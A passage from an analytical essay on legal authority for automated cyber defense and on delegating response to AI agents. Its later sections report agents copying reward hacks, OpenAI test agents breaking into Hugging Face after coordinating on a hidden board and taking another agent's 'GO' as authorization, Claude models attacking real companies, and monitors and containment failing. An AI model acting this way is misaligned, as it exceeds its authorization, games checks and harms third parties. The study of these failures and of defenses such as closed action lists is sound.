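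The central standard requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has no agreed definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That is a fair reason, since a missile leaves much less time to respond than a slow drone. But the standard gives little help to an officer who wants to know what is legal. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an army colonel developing defenses against drones who believed that the earlier version of the policy forbade automation that it expressly exempted from senior review.

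Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. Outsiders also can't easily check how officials apply it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Defense Department said little when asked how it was conducting the reviews.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was September 3, but by early December there seemed to be no public report of a new version, which would leave the 2023 text in force. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) describes the memorandum as ordering a sweeping revision of Biden-era limits on military AI. Meanwhile, the Pentagon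 is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a December memo set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command may therefore be ready before the new rules are public.

None of this governs software that defends or attacks computers, because the directive excludes autonomous capabilities in cyberspace.

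### A company's own network

A company needs little special authority to disconnect its own machines. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies run defensive measures on their own systems, and on other people's if the owners consent in writing. A customer can give that consent in its contract with a security firm, so that the firm's software may isolate the customer's laptop at night. The act does not cover measures that destroy or substantially harm anyone else's system.

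Having the legal right to act doesn't settle who is liable for a mistake. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024, Delta Air Lines sued the company over what Delta said were about $500 million in losses, and CrowdStrike pointed to the limits on liability in their contract. A hospital that automatically disconnects its own server acts within its rights as owner, but a patient harmed as a result may still sue. This uncertainty gives organizations a reason not to let automatic defense software act on important machines, even where the law allows it.

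### Other people's computers at home

Private firms are generally not allowed to counterattack. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization and has no exception for self-defense. Britain's Computer Misuse Act is similar.

The ban exists mainly because the server often belongs to somebody else. Attackers route their traffic through computers they have already hacked, so the company in our example might wipe the records of a dentist's office. A private strike can also ruin evidence that the police need or provoke a foreign government. Members of the US Congress proposed an exception in 2017 and again in 2019, but Congress never passed it. It would have let victims enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack, provided they notified the FBI first and did not destroy other people's data.

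Courts can also authorize defensive action in advance, but more slowly. Microsoft has repeatedly obtained orders to take over internet addresses that criminals used to control hacked computers. In its case against the Russian group Fancy Bear, the judge approved a class of seizures and appointed a special master who could approve further ones without a new hearing, which shortened Microsoft's wait for each new address.

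Police can go further, usually with a warrant. Since 2016, a single US judge has been able to issue a warrant covering hacked computers in many districts. The FBI used this authority in April 2021 to delete intruders' software from hundreds of private mail servers without telling the owners beforehand. The warrant came on April 9, more than five weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws behind the break-ins on March 2. That delay is tolerable for cleaning up after intruders, but it is too long to stop one who needs 29 minutes.

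Japan has chosen a faster procedure. Its parliament passed two laws on active cyber defense in May 2025, and the powers to enter and neutralize attacking computers took effect on October 1, 2026. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* (2025), specially designated police officers may enter a computer and disable the threat when an attack seems to be under way and they need to act immediately to prevent serious harm. They need prior approval from an independent commission, but in an emergency they may act first and notify it afterward.

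Critics object that no judge is involved. Japan Press Weekly, which is close to the Japanese Communist Party, argues that the police can enter servers without a warrant and that arbitrary use of the law will probably increase surveillance. The commission partly answers this objection because it is not part of the police. *Japan launches active cyberdefense program* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reports that the commission will assess whether the government's actions were appropriate. After two months of operation, it is hard to tell whether the commission will be as strict as a court.

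### Computers abroad

Defenders can't act only on domestic computers. Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026) cites Japanese agency figures that 99.4 percent of observed attack traffic came from foreign addresses. Most of that traffic is probably routine scanning, but serious attackers also use servers abroad.

Japanese police must consult the foreign minister before they act on a foreign system. If a sophisticated foreign attacker hits the government or critical infrastructure, the prime minister can also order the armed forces to respond, with approval from the commission and from the body that oversees the police. TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026) quotes a senior official comparing the new power to the ability to strike enemy bases.

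Suppose the police need 30 minutes to trace an attack to a foreign server, three hours to get the commission's approval, an hour to consult the minister and 10 minutes to disable the server, for a total of 280 minutes. In an emergency they can skip the commission's approval, which cuts the total to 100 minutes, 60 of them spent on the consultation. Nobushige Takamizawa, a former defense official, told the government's advisers that such operations need speed and improvisation, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *テーマ別会合「アクセス・無害化措置」（第２回）議論の概要*. But he also wanted a central command to weigh diplomatic and other options before any strong measure, which takes time.

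The United States delegates more of this authority and publishes less about it. A 2012 directive from President Obama required the president's approval, after consultation among agencies, for cyber operations with significant consequences. Trump replaced it in 2018 with a secret memorandum, NSPM-13. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, explained in 2020 that the memorandum lets the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. In 2018 Congress also authorized action against sustained campaigns of attacks by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The armed services committees must receive written notice of sensitive operations within 48 hours.

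This kind of delegation probably saves days or weeks of meetings between departments, but a response still takes longer than seconds because military planners have to choose a target and work out how to get in. The 2026 US cyber strategy, quoted in RUSI's *Licence to Operate*, favors acting "swiftly, deliberately, and proactively to disable cyber threats", which suggests that the administration wants to use its delegated powers more.

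Britain's Intelligence Services Act of 1994 is a clearer example of authority for a class of acts. A minister can authorize the intelligence agencies to carry out a specified kind of act abroad, and the authorization lapses after six months unless the minister renews it. An independent commissioner reviews its use. The government also published a guide to its offensive cyber doctrine in 2023. RUSI wants more openness of this sort because, it argues, public trust gives the National Cyber Force its "licence to operate". Its article also describes Germany as drafting a law that could allow wider use of offensive cyber powers in peacetime.

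### When a foreign government has no right to object

Domestic law can't settle whether a country may disable a server in another country. Governments disagree about whether entering the server could violate the other country's sovereignty. Britain holds that no separate rule of sovereignty forbids such an intrusion, while France holds that entering French systems without permission may violate its sovereignty.

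If it is a violation, the defending state needs a justification. The UN Charter allows force in self-defense against an armed attack, but most cyberattacks do too little damage to count as one. For lesser wrongs, a state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break its obligations to another state but are lawful as a response to that state's wrongdoing. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but governments and courts widely rely on them.

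Suppose an intelligence agency in country A disrupts hospitals in country B. B may disable the server the agency is using if A is legally responsible for the attack and the attack breaks A's obligations to B. B's response must be proportionate to the injury, must not involve force, and must aim to make A stop, not to punish it. The response must also be reversible as far as possible. B must call on A to stop, give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate, though it may skip the notice and the offer if it must act urgently to preserve its rights. Britain goes further and denies that it must always give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion.

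| Condition | What software can check in seconds | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful act | Whether an intrusion is under way | Whether the intrusion breaks a state's obligations |
| Responsible state | Which address the attack comes from | Who controls the attacker |
| Proportionality | Whether the response stays within preset limits | Whether those limits suit this injury |
| Notice | Whether a prepared message has gone out | Which government should receive it, if the attacker is unknown |
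| Urgency | How fast the damage is growing | Whether a warning would have worked |
| Aim and duration | Whether the attack has stopped | Whether the other state intends to resume it |

Which state is responsible is by far the hardest condition to check. China's agency for computer emergencies blamed the United States for Volt Typhoon, a campaign that Western agencies attribute to China. RUSI thinks the Chinese claim is almost certainly false, but software that relied on public accusations would find one against each country. AI agents make tracing even harder. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million agent accounts. Even finding the person who runs an agent doesn't show which government, if any, directs that person.

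Officials could do the slow work of attribution beforehand. They might spend months establishing that a certain group works for country A, list the group's servers, and let software immediately disable any listed server that attacks a hospital. The software would only have to match an address. But the list would go out of date as the group rented new servers, and a third party could hijack a listed server to provoke a strike on A.

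Under international law, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, and if it is wrong about who was responsible, its response is itself unlawful. If the list identifies the right state 95 percent of the time, the software acts 20 times a year, and errors are independent, the chance of acting against the wrong state at least once in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A human expert who is right 95 percent of the time would do no better over 20 operations, but would probably carry out fewer and might notice something odd.

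A state can plead necessity even if no other state is responsible for the danger. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the state it affects. Jiji Press' *政府有識者会議、通信監視へ法整備を 日本・外国間も対象* reports that the Japanese government's advisers had a similar case in mind when they called the new powers indispensable. Necessity might also cover a rogue AI running on rented servers in a country that knows nothing about it. Countermeasures would be unavailable in that case unless the country had itself done something wrong. But the "only way" test is hard to meet. Breaking into the server would fail it if the hosting company would suspend the account after one phone call.

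*「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (山口, 2025), a paper from the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, concludes that countermeasures or necessity could justify Japan's operations even if they violate sovereignty. The paper recommends preparing graduated plans for different attacks, testing actions beforehand to keep their effects within the intended range, and disclosing enough to defend the action internationally. Testing would especially help with proportionality, since people can measure in advance what a given action does to a server.

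Consent would avoid most of these difficulties. A state that agrees to an operation on its territory can't complain that the operation violated its sovereignty. Friendly governments could therefore agree in advance to let each other disable certain kinds of servers, provided they give notice within an hour and pay compensation for mistakes. Nobody would have to prove which state was behind the attack. The agreement wouldn't cover servers in hostile countries, but attackers often rent servers in friendly ones, where the connections are good and the traffic looks ordinary.

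### Lawful control or a blank check

Supporters of standing authority can argue that it is a form of control. Legislators and officials write the limits while they have time to think, others can criticize the text, and the person who acts knows the limits beforehand. Without such a text, officers in a crisis may do nothing or act on their own idea of what their superiors would want. Eisenhower's repeated edits show the care that leaders can take in advance but not during an attack.

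Critics can answer that a broad enough text authorizes almost anything. The person who decides in the moment what counts as a "major assault", an appropriate level of judgment or an emergency is usually the one who wants to act, so what happens afterward matters a great deal.

| Authority | What it covers | Who checks it from outside | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's nuclear instructions | Listed attacks, when nobody could consult the president in time | Nobody | Never |
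| Directive 3000.09's waiver | Supervised local defense against objects | Nobody routinely | No fixed time |
| US military cyber operations | Secret | Committees of Congress | Within 48 hours, if sensitive |
| British intelligence operations abroad | Acts of a described kind | An independent commissioner | Afterward |
| Japan's cyber powers | Serious attacks that need an immediate response | An independent commission | Before, or afterward in an emergency |

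By this comparison, Eisenhower's instructions came closest to granting unlimited authority, even though he took care over the wording. NSPM-13 is harder to place because the public can't compare any operation with its text. Members of Congress can learn about individual operations, but the administration took more than a year to let them read the memorandum.

The British six-month limit requires a minister to review each authorization again. But the US law that lets companies run defensive measures lapsed on October 1, 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress took six weeks to revive it temporarily. During the lapse, companies could still disconnect their own laptops, but they lost some of the law's protection when they shared information about attacks.

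Liability is the weakest of the safeguards when governments act. In 1996, eight years after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. A foreign company that loses a server to a mistaken cyber operation may never find out who disabled it, and then it can't seek compensation. This makes compulsory reports to an independent body more important, because that body may be the only one able to tell the victim.

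Japan's law has the strongest review on paper, but fast attacks could make prior approval rare. The police may use their powers only when they need to act immediately, and they may skip the commission's prior approval in an emergency. Those two conditions are so similar that most operations might qualify for the exception, and the commission would learn of them only afterward. The Japanese parliament could check whether this is happening by asking the commission each year how many operations went ahead without its approval, and how many of those it would have refused.

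## Letting adaptive AI agents choose the response

Fixed rules like the invented company's laptop rule are easy to inspect but tend to miss attacks the people who wrote them didn't foresee. An adaptive AI agent might recognize such an attack and improvise a response, but the manager who authorizes it relies on its judgment about what counts as an attack, how much disruption is acceptable and when to stop. If the agent judges badly, or pursues something the manager didn't want, clear orders may not help much.

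An agent's flexibility makes it useful against new attacks but also harder to approve in advance. This tradeoff is not absolute, because a fixed rule can catch some new attacks if it reacts to their effects, such as mass encryption, and an agent may not need a broad goal to be flexible.

### Does flexible defense need broad goals?

Suppose the company's agent may apply only six kinds of action, such as isolating a machine or suspending an account, to any of 500 laptops and their users. That gives it 3,000 possible steps, which the manager can approve as a list. Three steps in a row can combine in 27 billion ways, so an agent that chooses well among them still has plenty of room to respond to an attack nobody has seen before, without needing permission to invent new steps.

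But the manager can't review 27 billion combinations, and some of them would be harmful, such as isolating the whole finance department on payday. Approving every action on a list therefore doesn't mean approving every way the agent might combine them. Capping the number of actions helps more. If the agent may isolate at most 20 laptops an hour and each mistake wastes 2 hours of work, the company loses at most 40 hours of work for each hour the agent runs, whether the agent is confused or misaligned. Nobody could calculate that limit for an agent that may rewrite any setting on the network.

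It is also unclear whether today's agents are skilled enough to choose the response. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point review agents that learn defense by trial and error in simulated networks. These agents choose containment actions quickly but struggle on networks unlike the ones they trained on. The researchers also describe a "control deficit", a widening gap between what AI agents can do in cyber operations and people's means of using them responsibly.

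A skilled agent's list may also lack the action it needs. At the educational institution, Defender blocked part of the attack by pausing new network policies. An agent that could only isolate machines and suspend accounts would have had no equally direct response.

Even a narrow goal needs interpretation. An agent told to keep intruders off the payroll server could do so by shutting the server down, which would stop staff from being paid. The manager could forbid that, but would also have to anticipate the other harmful ways to meet the goal. Fixed rules require the same kind of foresight, although a closed list of permitted actions reduces the problem.

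### What Britain plans to build

The most ambitious public plan for defensive agents is the UK's Cyber Shield. Officials first mentioned it in April 2026, and the NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, gave more detail on July 7. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses as an attacker does, and "blue" agents would defend the same systems in real time. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* lists energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services among the sectors the plan would cover.

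The agents would find and fix software flaws, contain intruders, and share what they learn with agents at other organizations. The plan also includes scanning British networks for exposed weaknesses and automatically blocking known malicious domains nationwide, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*.

Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* says that the systems' owners, government bodies or regulators would set the limits within which the agents work. The agents would be able to run operations for the whole country or act under a single organization's authority. Those two levels could conflict, for example if the national system tried to block a domain that a hospital's supplier uses. News reports of the plan don't explain who would decide in that case.

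The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* notes that automated scanning already exists in some form but fully autonomous repair does not yet. The agents would first identify flaws and threats and later carry out automated repair, according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, has spoken of an operational system within five years, but the NCSC's July plan gave no timetable.

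Security professionals welcomed the idea but doubted it would work as described. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching would keep defense from running at machine speed, and that public bodies might struggle to pay for it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the flaws the agents found. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said that British organizations often have weak passwords and badly configured systems, and that many of these failures are not the kind of technical flaw an agent would flag.

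All of these critics work for companies that sell security products or services, so they may have an interest in how the government spends its money. But the NCSC itself expects "significant delivery challenges". The critics' doubts are mostly about cost and practicality. They say less about whether the agents would do what their owners intended. The NCSC includes this in its requirements, asking for agents that users can trust to make safe and significant changes to live systems.

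### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Agents that share what they learn can also share bad habits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to pass particular test cases. An agent that couldn't complete the task was supposed to stop and explain why.

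In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated by making their code pass the faulty test. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The effect varied between models. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent in GPT-4.1, but only from 17 to 58 percent in a newer OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so these results don't show that one company's models are reliably safer.

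Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents may learn a method from the record as well as infer approval, since it contains working code for a test that honest code can't pass. Warnings from honest agents helped most when the system had not yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one labeled as accepted.

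Suppose the invented company judges its defensive agents by how many alerts they resolve, and one agent resolves a difficult alert by marking it as harmless. If a shared log records this as a success, other agents may start doing the same. An information exchange like the one planned for the Cyber Shield could spread that shortcut to other organizations along with the useful warnings. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The company could similarly count an alert as resolved only if a separate check the next day finds no trace of an intruder.

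The experiments don't show how often a defensive agent would take such a shortcut. Every task was a programming problem that no honest solution could fully pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents do sometimes start cheating on their own, though. In one experiment with live teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

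The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case among agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to make the checking software accept false proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the false ones while looking for good techniques.

### Test agents that attacked real companies

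In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test measured how well OpenAI's models could exploit software flaws when run with fewer safeguards than its products have. It had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for help elsewhere, found ways onto the internet and began leaving messages for one another.

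OpenAI let three outside researchers study what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They recognized that it was outside their task and unethical, but wanted to help their "peers" and hoped to learn how the test was scored. They gained nothing from the attack because they had already worked out the answers, and OpenAI's scoring did not check how they had obtained them.

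OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although the other agent had no authority to grant it. Some agents refused to take part.

That exchange points to a risk in letting defensive agents coordinate. If a defensive agent accepts orders from any agent that sounds official, an intruder who can write to the same channel might order it to stand down or disconnect the wrong machines. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, and a company could also have ordinary software check who sent each order.

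Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident, 93 percent came from the 198 that no model had solved. A defensive agent can also face an impossible task. An agent ordered to remove an intruder completely may find that the intruder's last foothold is on a supplier's server, which the company has no right to enter. The company therefore needs to specify in its orders when the agent should stop and report that it has failed.

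The incident is weaker evidence about how an ordinary defensive agent would behave. These agents had instructions to exploit software, and about 95 percent of those involved ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Anderson adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easier to influence than most.

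OpenAI also found that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. That may still not be enough at scale. If such behavior fell from 10 percent of cases to 0.1 percent, it would still occur about ten times a year in a defense that handled 10,000 incidents annually.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without access to the internet, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left them connected to it.

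| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Recognized in all four runs that the company was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

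Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the false instructions support it. They don't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that a company was real. Anthropic also cautions that three separate incidents can't establish that newer models behave better.

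A defensive agent could make similar mistakes about its situation. If it assumes that every machine it can reach belongs to its owner, it may disconnect a supplier's server. If it takes a real attack for a drill, it may hold back. A list of the company's machines would prevent many mistakes of the first kind, if somebody keeps it up to date.

These two companies' incidents are not the only ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count isn't a failure rate, because it leaves out how often agents worked without trouble.

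### A closed list with checked targets

Companies can use an agent without fully trusting it if other software checks each step. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, advises developers to treat a language model as an untrusted writer of code and to check its output before anything runs. These checks are especially important for a defensive agent because the logs it reads contain text that attackers wrote.

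Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built a defense on this principle in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. Most of the team works for Clone Systems, a security company. Their language model reads an alert and can propose only six kinds of action: blocking an internet address, stopping a program, quarantining a file, deleting a file, disabling a user's account, or running a script from a prepared template.

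The model supplies the target, such as an internet address, but never writes the command. Ordinary code checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right form, then fills in a prepared command. The code also limits how many actions can run at once and makes the system wait before repeating an action against the same target.

A second layer screens the text going into and out of the model for planted instructions and private data. It raised the share of 200 attack texts recognized from 25.0 percent with the model alone to 94.5 percent, and wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But the median delay per request rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14, because text that passes the screen requires three calls to a language model instead of one. Putting a smaller, faster model in front cut the median delay to 0.18 seconds, but the system then caught only 58 percent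 of the attack texts.

Koutidis and colleagues also fed the system 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the model proposed 41 actions. It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. Once, it tried to stop a program but named the wrong target, in a form the code would have rejected. In the other four cases, the attacker was using a stolen account, and the model proposed blocking an internet address instead of disabling the account.

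The paper counts those four as contained because blocking an address is a permitted action. The list of permitted actions limited the harm from the model's mistake but didn't stop the attack, since an intruder with a working password can often log in again from another address. Checking the form of an address also doesn't show whether it belongs to an attacker or to the company that processes the payroll, so the agent needs a second list, of targets it must never act on.

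Every proposed action waited for a person's approval, and none ran, so the study doesn't show how well the system would work alone. Each proposal took 19 to 58 seconds to produce, which would often be too slow against the fastest intruders even if the company had approved every action in advance.

The actions available to an agent also need to be chosen carefully. An advocate of narrow delegation would remove file deletion from the list. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their list favors containment, and that patching a machine or restoring its old settings would require a longer list or a person's approval.

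The list is also only as secure as the software that enforces it. OpenAI's test environment was also a limit outside the model, and the agents got past it through previously unknown flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A closed list therefore protects well against a confused agent, but less well against a very capable one that is trying to get around it.

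### Rules that AI drafts for later use

Adaptive AI can also help between attacks by drafting new rules that people read before the next one. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested something close to this on AI agents' own unsafe actions, such as copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. After the agent uses certain tools, AIR checks whether an incident has occurred. If so, it has the agent contain the damage, repair it where possible, and then draft a rule to block similar plans in future.

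When the researchers wrote the incident checks by hand, detection, repair and prevention each succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Drafting a preventive rule took 36 to 94 seconds on average, depending on the kind of agent. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, although the agents failed 32 of those tasks for other reasons. The checks made safe tasks take about 40 percent longer.

AIR puts its new rules into effect without human approval. A company could instead require a manager to approve each rule first, which would turn the AI's improvisation into ordinary pre-delegation. The first attack would still succeed, or people would have to stop it themselves, but software could respond to the second one immediately. This would help most in a campaign against many companies, since a rule drafted at the first victim could protect the others.

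The manager would have to read the drafts carefully. Xiao and colleagues also had GPT-5 write the incident checks and tested them uncorrected. The checks detected between 85 and 96 percent of incidents, depending on the kind of agent. Some were too specific, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but missed other dangerous objects. Others were so vague that they could cause false alarms, and a few required the agent to do something impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people need to check and correct the rules.

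AIR's rules are also in plain English, so a model still has to decide whether a plan matches a rule. A manager who approves such a rule knows less about what will happen than one who approves a limit of 200 encrypted files a minute. For network defense, it would be safer to have the AI draft rules with measurable triggers where possible.

Xiao and colleagues did not test AIR against network intruders, who would try to exploit it. An attacker might, for instance, stage an incident that appears to be caused by a harmless program the company needs, so that the AI drafts a rule against it. A manager who knows the business has a reasonable chance of noticing the mistake.

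### When the defender, the monitor and the attacker think alike

Another safeguard is to have separate systems detect an attack, choose the response and check that choice, so that an agent that proposes disconnecting a server can't approve its own plan. OpenAI normally uses software to monitor its models' reasoning, but did not run it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, although the company had improved that monitor with hindsight.

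An alert also has to lead to action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board and decided the test did not need to stop.

Separate systems help much less if they share a flaw. Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that when one copy of a model goes wrong in some situation, other copies are likely to go wrong there too. He therefore wants each monitor to be a different model from the one it monitors, ideally from a different family.

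The outside investigation of the OpenAI incident gives some support for this. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyze it, even though some of the agents in the attack ran on that model. They found that the model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was analyzing. They saw no specific case of the model lying to them, but could not rule that out. They did not compare it with another company's model, which might have been just as uncritical.

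In other tests, a copy of the same model was a good checker. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed and still rejected nearly every cheat. In Koutidis and colleagues' study, one model served as both the analyst and the screen, and the screen caught most of the attack texts. Both checkers had to answer fairly clear questions, such as whether a log contained planted instructions. The task in Wijk and colleagues' study was probably harder because it involved judging long, confusing records of other agents' reasoning. The smaller model that missed many of the attack texts came from a different family, so using a different model isn't an improvement if it is much less capable.

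The shared flaw becomes more dangerous when the attacker has the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals use defensive agents, and any given deceptive text has a 5 percent chance of fooling an agent. If the agents are different and fail independently, each text fools about five of them. If they are identical and always react in the same way, each text fools either all 100 or none. The average is still five, but an attacker who tests texts on a private copy of the agent needs an average of 20 tries to find one that works on every hospital.

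This matters for the Cyber Shield, which would offer organizations standardized agents, according to teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield' initiative for UK cyber defence*. Standardized agents are cheaper to test and easier to correct, and a hospital with few security staff would struggle to build its own. The NCSC could approve agents based on several models, so that one deceptive text would be less likely to work on all of them, but this would cost more.

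If the red and blue agents run on the same model, the red agent may overlook the weaknesses that the blue agent fails to defend. One red agent running on the attackers' favorite model could still be useful, because it would be more likely to find the weaknesses they will find. The four attackers that CrowdStrike profiled all used Claude Code, so defenders can sometimes make a good guess at which model attackers favor.

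### Authority that expires

A company can also limit how long an agent may act. Suppose the invented company authorizes its agent to isolate laptops only in the first 30 minutes after an alert, and the software starts trying to reach the manager as soon as the alert comes in. If that takes 40 minutes, the agent has no authority for the last ten, possibly in the middle of an attack. A one-hour limit would avoid that gap, but an agent can do a lot in an hour, so the permission would still need its cap on actions.

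Ending the agent's session when its permission expires may also keep bad behavior from carrying over to the next incident. In Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent. A company could therefore start a new agent for each incident and pass on only a short summary, though the new agent would lack some useful knowledge of the network.

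Resetting a system is not enough if the conditions that caused the problem remain. In early July, OpenAI's staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system that the agents had been misusing, which also erased the agents' message board. New test runs then began with the same kind of impossible task, and by July 8 agents had set up another board. An expiry date also removes only the access that people know they granted. OpenAI's agents used passwords they had found on the internet, which kept working until Hugging Face revoked them.
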